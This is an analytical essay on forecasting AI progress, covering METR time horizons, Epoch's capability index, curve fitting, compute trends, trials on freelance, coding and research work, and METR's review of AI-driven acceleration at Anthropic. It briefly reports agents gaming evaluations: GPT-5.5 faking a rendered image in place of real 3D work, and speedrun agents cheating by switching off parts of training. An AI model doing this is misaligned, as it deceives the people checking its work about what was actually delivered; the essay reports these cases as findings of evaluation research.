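The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because developers have not trained their models for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, so the faster rate may not apply to work that is harder to check.

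### Points and hours

Epoch AI confirms the rule of thumb that a rise of about 5 points on its index corresponds to one doubling of METR's time horizon, at least as of the index's launch. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times a year, or once every four months.

Index scores convert only loosely to time horizons. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same index score, but METR's January horizons for them are 214 and 320 minutes. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the index rose by 29 points while the horizon doubled 7.7 times, or less than 4 points per doubling.

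Neither index points nor hours is the correct scale for measuring progress. The index rises in a straight line, but each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, so those odds grow exponentially. Epoch also cautions that other things people care about may not change linearly with index points.

Hours are easier to picture, but extrapolating them soon gives strange results. Five more years at 14 points a year would add 70 points, or 14 doublings. A 16-hour horizon would become 262,000 hours, or about 130 years of full-time work. Hardly any job contains a single task that long, so the horizon would stop being a useful measure well before the end of 2031, even if progress never slowed.

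Hours are also an uneven measure of difficulty. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and re-analyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It replaces the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces.

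Their curve of difficulty against task length is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. For an AI system, a half-hour task in METR's suite is therefore barely harder than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

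To check this, they divided the tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together, and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The spline models did better than a refined version of METR's method on all 12 measures, though some of the differences were small. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimate falls outside METR's original 95% interval.

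Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, and their result mainly affects its earlier part. The leading models crossed the stretch where difficulty barely rises with task length between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so some of those doublings represent little added ability. Since then the horizon has grown from one hour to at least 16 hours, a range over which difficulty rises steadily with length, so the recent doublings represent, if anything, more added ability than the early ones.

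Forecasts extrapolate beyond METR's tasks, which go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length along the same line. If 300-hour tasks are no harder than 30-hour ones, models will cross that range quickly without becoming much more capable. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall there while models keep improving. The earlier dates for a work-month and a work-year assume neither happens.

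### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped curves

Two other shapes can look much like an exponential for years. A hyperbolic curve has the form

y(t) = a + b / (t0 − t)

so its growth keeps accelerating and it becomes infinite at the date t0. This is a simple mathematical version of a "singularity". A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out almost exponentially and then flattens towards a ceiling.

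METR found that an exponential fits its time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. In Epoch AI's comparison, several upward-bending curves forecast any single measure about as well as the two straight lines did, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Epoch did not test a logistic curve.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the growth follows an S-curve. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

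That comparison favours the S-curve because it judges both curves by the criterion used to fit the S-curve, as they partly acknowledge. They fitted the S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, which depend almost entirely on the few most recent models. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a threefold miss counts the same in 2019 as in 2025.

Newer models are a bigger problem for the logistic fit. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point and had a horizon of 137 minutes on the original suite. If the fitted curve passes close to that value, its ceiling is below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on the same suite. Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper,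 reached about 12 hours on the enlarged suite. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous one, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

Their second model is more interesting because it proposes a cause for the growth. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning kept the horizon growing as basic ability began to level off.

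They also prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows quickly until the last one passes its inflection point, and then flattens. In this simplified version, the growth rate falls each time a curve levels off. METR's doubling time became shorter in 2024, so the simplified version can explain the data only if a new component joined the product, and they treat reasoning as that component. Anyone who extrapolates the exponential is therefore assuming that breakthroughs of that size will keep arriving. Such breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but another is not guaranteed.

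Curve fitting can't settle the matter while the horizon is far below a possible ceiling. Let E be the exponential and K the ceiling. The logistic curve that begins on the same path is

L = E / (1 + E/K)

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 hours. When the logistic curve is at 16 hours, the exponential is at 16.3, a difference of 1.6%. When the exponential reaches 1,000 hours, after six more doublings, or two years at four months each, the logistic curve is at 500. The gap reaches half a doubling only when the logistic curve is at about 290 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was already much wider than that, running from 5 to 66 hours.

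A ceiling also has to be low to affect replacement much. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the horizon reaches a work-month of 167 hours only about one month later than under exponential growth. It never reaches a work-year of 2,000 hours, though most jobs may not require a horizon that long.

### Training compute and better algorithms

The causes of growth offer a better guide to how long it will last. Training compute is the number of calculations that a developer uses to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is about how much of it a given level of capability requires. Ho and colleagues relate the two through

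C = k · ln F + b

where F is training compute, b rises as methods improve, and k is the gain from more compute when methods stay the same. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since each generation used one recipe. The average was 0.168.

The logarithm means that steady gains on the index need exponentially growing inputs. Ho and colleagues also provide a formula that converts capability into METR's horizon. Combined with the logarithmic relationship, the formula implies that if the methods don't change, doubling the horizon takes about three times as much training compute, and ten times the compute makes the horizon about four times as long.

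Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 6 each year, with a range from no improvement to a factor of 50. When they include only the models with the most efficient methods at each time, they estimate a factor of 9, with a range from 3 to 40. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was much lower for LLaMA 3.1 than for the two earlier generations, for reasons they could not identify.

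By these estimates, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly 0.30 from better methods and 0.25 from growth in training compute, which increased by a factor of about 4.5 a year. The next table uses the same figures to estimate what would happen to the horizon if training compute had stopped growing in May 2026, when the horizon was 16 hours.

| What keeps growing | Doubling time | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
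|---|---|---|
| Compute and methods | 4.1 months | September 2028 |
| Methods only, high estimate | 4.5 months | December 2028 |
| Methods only, central estimate | 7.6 months | October 2030 |
| Methods only, low estimate | 22.5 months | 2039 |

On the central estimate, an immediate freeze would delay the work-year by about two years, still within the five-year period. On the low estimate, the delay would be more than a decade, so the uncertainty about algorithms matters more than the choice between an exponential and an S-curve. The table probably understates the delay, because researchers need compute to test new methods, though AI that speeds up the research would shorten it. The conversion into hours is based on models released up to 2025 and may no longer hold.

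Compute growth will have to slow eventually. At 4.5 times a year, compute grows about 1,800-fold in five years. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and the price of a calculation falls tenfold over those five years. A run that kept up with this growth would then cost about $185 billion, and two years later, at the same rates, about $1.5 trillion. If the energy per calculation also falls tenfold, a run that draws 100 megawatts today would need over 18 gigawatts after five years, roughly the output of 18 large nuclear reactors.

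Construction time limits growth as well as money, because power stations and the factories for processors and memory chips take years to build. Under these assumptions, compute could keep growing at its recent rate for a few more years, but sustaining that rate into the 2030s would be very hard. Those who expect AI to replace people by 2031 are mostly relying on growth while it is still affordable.

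### Running costs and the case for a slowdown

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model do more computation on each task, for instance by working longer or trying several solutions. This is called inference scaling. The philosopher Toby Ord attributes much of the recent progress to it and expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every user, whereas extra computation at run time costs money on every task. Making a model think ten times as long makes each use roughly ten times as expensive. Thinking time can therefore keep increasing only until the AI costs as much as the person it would replace.

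Reinforcement learning may have provided a one-off boost too. If a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, increasing that amount tenfold adds only 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase adds about 80%, and a third makes the total more than five times as large. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

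Prices in 2026 give Ord's argument some support. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that a full run of Artificial Analysis's tests cost $9,940 with Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for the same amount of text.

But the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling quickly. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40% of the cost per task. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which cost $8 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Claude Fable 5 had cost $10 and $50 in June. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE,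 a coding benchmark, up from 56.3% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Expensive computation at run time often achieves a level of performance that later models provide for less. This weakens the argument from cost but doesn't eliminate it. If raising the record depends on spending more per task each year, its growth will slow when customers refuse to pay more, even while performance already reached keeps getting cheaper.

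A return to the older pace of growth would not be enough to keep the horizon below a work-year through 2031. If the horizon doubled every four months until January 2027 and then every seven, as it did over the long run, it would reach a work-year at the end of 2029. If growth fell to 6 index points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, a doubling would take about ten months and the horizon would reach a work-year in early 2031. For it to stay below a work-year through 2031, growth would have to slow much more sharply, or longer tasks would have to be far harder for AI than their length suggests.

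## Trials of AI on realistic work

Some researchers give AI a whole piece of paid work and ask people whether the result is good enough. Others let people use AI in their own work and measure what changes. Both kinds of trial are slower and more expensive than automatic scoring, so there are few of them and most are small. But they include much that METR's timed tasks leave out, such as large existing projects and results that someone has to look at or listen to.

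### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete entire freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, which took professionals over 6,000 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000. The average project therefore took over 25 hours and was worth $600.

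The AI agent gets a client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The main result is the automation rate, which is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

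*Remote Labor Index*, the original paper, reports that the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. With 240 projects, the 95% interval around that rate runs from roughly 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives 16.1% for the best rate.

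The odds of success grew by a factor of about seven in eight months. If they kept growing at that pace, the success rate would reach 58% in March 2027 and 91% in November 2027. I put little weight on those dates, because they rest on two data points and the test conditions changed between them.

The newer agents worked on a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the money ran out. Some of the increase therefore comes from the better set-up rather than the models.

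The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. If every project had used the full $150, each success would have cost about $950, including the money spent on failures. That is more than the $600 an average project was worth, and it excludes the cost of checking which deliverables are good.

Checking the work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens and inspects the files, and calibrated it on earlier models, whose combined rate was 3.3%. On newer models, it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, two to three times what human evaluators found. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D project, and operating such software is among the things current agents do worst. The AI judge did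 rank the models in roughly the right order, so it may still be useful for tracking relative progress.

The results also cast doubt on applying time horizons outside software. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. When work varies this much, knowing when AI reaches a work-month horizon is little help in predicting which projects it can do.

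### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, gives a much more favourable picture. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and OpenAI released 220 of them. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. A grader from the same occupation compares the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judges whether one is better or they are equally good.

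In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in April 2026, 84.9% for GPT-5.5. On the Remote Labor Index, however, GPT-5.2 equalled a professional on only 2.5% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval deliverables are largely documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can write directly or produce with a short program. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D design, video or audio, where the agent has to operate graphical software and notice when something looks or sounds wrong. The freelance projects are also longer, but success on them doesn't fall with length, so length probably explains little of the difference.

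The scoring also differs. A GDPval grader picks the better of two deliverables, and in OpenAI's study, two human graders agreed 71% of the time. An AI deliverable with minor faults can win if the professional's also has faults or is less well presented. Evaluators of the freelance projects ask whether a paying client would accept the work, and one unusable file can be enough for a project to fail.

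GDPval is the more relevant test for an accountant or a lawyer, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant for an animator. General replacement requires success on both, but Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even this would not be enough. They reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents, and expect scores to rise with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, and somebody has already talked to the client, decided what to make and collected the files. High scores would therefore not show that AI can do a digital profession from end to end.

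### Experienced developers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial that is still widely cited as evidence that AI slows programmers down. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on large open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The tasks took about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

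The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may therefore be unreliable.

The developers knew their projects very well and had high standards. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the time they spent reading and rejecting the rest was mostly wasted. Some developers were also new to Cursor. The only developer with more than 50 hours' experience of it worked faster with AI, though one case is very weak evidence. METR never claimed that the study's overall result applied to other programmers or later models.

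METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable and says the true acceleration was probably larger than these estimates.

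The reason is that developers had come to depend on AI. Some declined to take part because they might have to work without it. Others joined but held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit.

Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would then cut her total from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If she leaves three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured total falls from 14 hours to 12, or by 14%. If she leaves out all five, the trial shows no effect.

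Many developers had also started to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. If a developer works on three tasks at once and finishes them all after three hours, each task took three hours. If each would have taken two hours without AI, a trial that times tasks separately would show a 50% slowdown, even though she had doubled her output.

The 2025 slowdown is therefore weak evidence about current tools, and the follow-up gives no good estimate of how much they help. METR is looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. These methods don't require anyone to work without AI, but they have no comparison group, so they depend on estimates of how long the work would have taken without it.

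### Novices in a laboratory

METR's developers knew more about their projects than any AI did. A trial in the summer of 2025 instead tested people with little experience of laboratory work in biology. In the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks.

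With AI, 5.2% of people (four of 77) completed it, and without AI, 6.6% (five of 76) did. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would more often than not have failed to detect it.

The results on the separate tasks were somewhat better for AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On growing cells, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The advice may have helped people with individual steps but not enough to get them through the whole sequence, which also requires manual skill and practice. That matters for occupations in which AI might let less experienced people take over an expert's work. But the trial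 used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what novices could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Code that passes its tests

People can also judge AI's work alone on tasks that a program has already scored, which shows what the program misses. METR did this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real faults in open-source software and a repair counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes from three of the projects and say whether they would accept each one and, if not, why.

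Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI's approval rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some broke other code or failed to fix the fault, and others were too poorly written to keep.

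This is a serious problem for anyone who uses test scores to measure finished work. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, even an agent that always passed the tests would produce acceptable work only half the time. Maintainers probably reject fewer of the short, simple changes, but a horizon based on their verdicts would still be much shorter than one based on tests.

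However, the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise a change after the maintainer's comments. For this reason, METR says the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities. Better instructions or a round of feedback might make many of the rejected changes acceptable. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. With those agents, the tests missed too many bad changes to replace human review of the code.

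### Open-ended research

Research is even harder to score, because part of the work is deciding what counts as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS papers (NeurIPS is a major machine learning conference). Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

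The split between engineering and research is informative, because a few years ago the engineering alone would have been far beyond any AI system. The rejections are weaker evidence. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so two papers by human researchers would both be rejected more often than not. The original authors may also have been stricter with answers that differed from their own. Two cases can show that agents sometimes fail at this kind of work, but they are too few to estimate how often.

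METR tried to put research ability on a continuous scale instead. Its "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes, is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement for the same money. If A(x) is the improvement from spending x dollars on an AI agent and H(x) is the improvement from spending it on people, the horizon is the amount x* at which

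A(x*) = H(x*)

The AI is better value than people only below that amount. The costs include running the AI, computing power for experiments and human working time.

METR estimated how much work went into speed gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR regards this figure as very uncertain.

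The agents started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. At METR's rate, people would have made it about 4% faster for $10,000. The expenditure horizons ran from $0 to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort over the whole contest.

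The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle. He liked one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 but described most of the others as adjusting parameters. The agents also cheated several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. Such tricks would have been worthless in practice, so people had to check the gains before counting them.

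The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the agents. They began after 77 earlier records had used up many of the easier ideas, and if the human cost per 1% is an average over the whole contest, it understates the cost of gains this late. METR tested only agents working alone, while most researchers use AI as an assistant. A researcher who gave the agents only cheap, well-defined improvements could in theory do better than either would alone. The trial also did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the horizon may already be much higher.

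In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These abilities matter for automating AI research, because research involves deciding which experiments are worth running and whether an argument for a conclusion is sound.

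Newsroom America quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but it also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both could be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough to use, or if the harsher verdict applies to other models. METR's own wording is the safer guide, and by that standard the models have made real progress but are still marginal at this task.

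A rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is much harder to extrapolate than a rise from one hour to sixteen, because verbal grades have no unit from which to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The gap between these tasks and coding is consistent with OpenAI's finding that success varies widely between kinds of research work. But the evaluation task gives some evidence that judgement has improved as well as coding.

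### Small samples and old models

All these trials involve a trade-off between precision and speed. Halving the uncertainty in the Remote Labor Index would take about four times as many projects. The extra 720 would cost around $430,000 at the same average price, not including the cost of judging the deliverables. Larger trials with people also take longer to recruit for and run, so the models they test are out of date by the time they finish. If horizons double every four months, a trial that takes a year from first task to publication describes models with an eighth of the horizon of current ones. Anthropic released two successors to Claude Fable 5 within five months of its freelance result. The trials are still the best evidence of how AI handles whole pieces of work, but a model's failure in one of them is a reason to test the next model rather than predict that it will fail too.

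## Records from inside the AI companies

AI companies use their newest models for months before outsiders can test them, so their own records are more up to date than any trial. The records also cover real work, mostly building better AI. But the companies decide what to count and what to publish. Anthropic let METR examine a lot of data and then removed much of it from the public report. OpenAI has published more figures, but it produced them itself.

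### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's account, which Zvi quotes, they could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic turned down a few requests. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

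The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and non-public evidence, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

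If the time horizon doubled every four months at the old pace, it would grow from 16 hours in May 2026 to a work-year in September 2028. At 1.9 times that pace, it would double about every two months and reach a work-year in August 2027, provided the speedup is real and lasts. This calculation assumes that index points still convert into hours at the old rate, which nobody has checked for models this strong.

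The estimate has risen gradually as newer models entered the data. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that accompanies a model's release) put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Zvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate, but he thinks the three internal models rule out that reading.

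Toby Ord is not persuaded, Rodriguez explains in a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, because Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. A straight line through scores on both sides of such a jump is steeper than the underlying trend. Once Ord allows for the jump, the acceleration falls to about 1.4, which would mean 17 months of progress in a year rather than 23. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but that doesn't fully resolve Ord's objection, because compute can grow steadily on average and still increase in large jumps.

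AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left in, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. It also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two. These checks help guard against a fluke in the data, but they would not necessarily remove the effect Ord describes.

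Anthropic might also have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than setting new records. Its acceleration looks smaller when METR compares its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says this could be because Anthropic was catching up or because its rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli looked at public data hoping to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

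OpenAI's own numbers show far less than a doubling in the pace of progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index. Epoch's figure for the best models from all companies since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two indexes use different benchmarks, so even that difference may not be real. A straight line fitted from August 2025 could also hide an acceleration in the last few months. Still, if AI assistance had doubled the pace across the industry for a whole year, OpenAI's index would probably show a larger increase.

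### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its research accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old rate, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so without the added help from AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate. The added help therefore makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With Ord's figure of 1.4 in place of 1.9, the same calculation gives 1.3. Both results slightly understate AI's total contribution, because Anthropic's researchers already used some AI before October 2025.

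METR reached its figure largely by ruling out other explanations. It found a marked acceleration surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growth in computing power. In the part of its report that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR argues that something other than training compute must therefore have grown a great deal. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that they could have sustained it for a year, whereas AI's share of the work grew throughout.

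Two other pieces of evidence support this. The faster growth begins in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers whom METR interviewed also said that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One described finding promising directions only because people can give Claude ten ideas at once and see what works.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since METR also says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If one of those started the acceleration, it may be a coincidence that Claude got better at coding at the same time. Ruling out other explanations works only if the list of them is complete, and a company growing as quickly as Anthropic changes many things in the same year, so the list could miss one.

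According to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. Anthropic did have more to spend. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold.

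This doesn't flatly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth only in training compute. A company can also spend more on experiments, staff, data and running AI agents. Spending on agents fits both explanations, because an agent that writes code is both an input Anthropic pays for and AI doing AI research. The disagreement matters mainly for what happens next. A gain from a burst of spending on people and experiments would last only while budgets kept growing at that rate, whereas each new model could add to a gain from better agents.

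Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence from the roughly 100-page report METR submitted. The agreement let Anthropic redact anything that was not public, while METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Those conclusions did depend on it, and the public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can dispute METR's view of the slope of the AECI, as Ord does, but must take its account of the cause largely on trust.

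Even full disclosure might not have settled the argument, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence allows several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That worry is reasonable, but it means that the best evidence on one of the most important questions about AI comes from one small team's reading of documents that its host then redacted.

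METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI can't make the most important contributions to model training on its own. However, interviewees saw early signs of AI working more independently in several parts of the training process.

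### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's published measures of its Claude use have grown far more than its index. In *When AI builds itself*, the company said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the phrase "large majority" from the company's August risk report. This share measures how much of the code Claude writes, not how much faster the work goes. An engineer who dictates every function to Claude and waits for it could reach 80% without saving any time.

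Code output per person is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and says some of his colleagues disagree with him.

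A simple formula shows how eight can become two. Let a researcher's output be

y = c^s · r^(1−s)

where c is the amount of coding, r is everything else, and s is coding's share of the effort. If c rises eightfold and r stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s. That is 2 if coding is a third of the job and 2.8 if it is half. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in coding is fourfold, and with a share of one third, output rises by only 1.6. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether AI's code is as compact and as useful as what people wrote before, and the maintainers in METR's study of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

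Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Every task Anthropic measured had some human involvement, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

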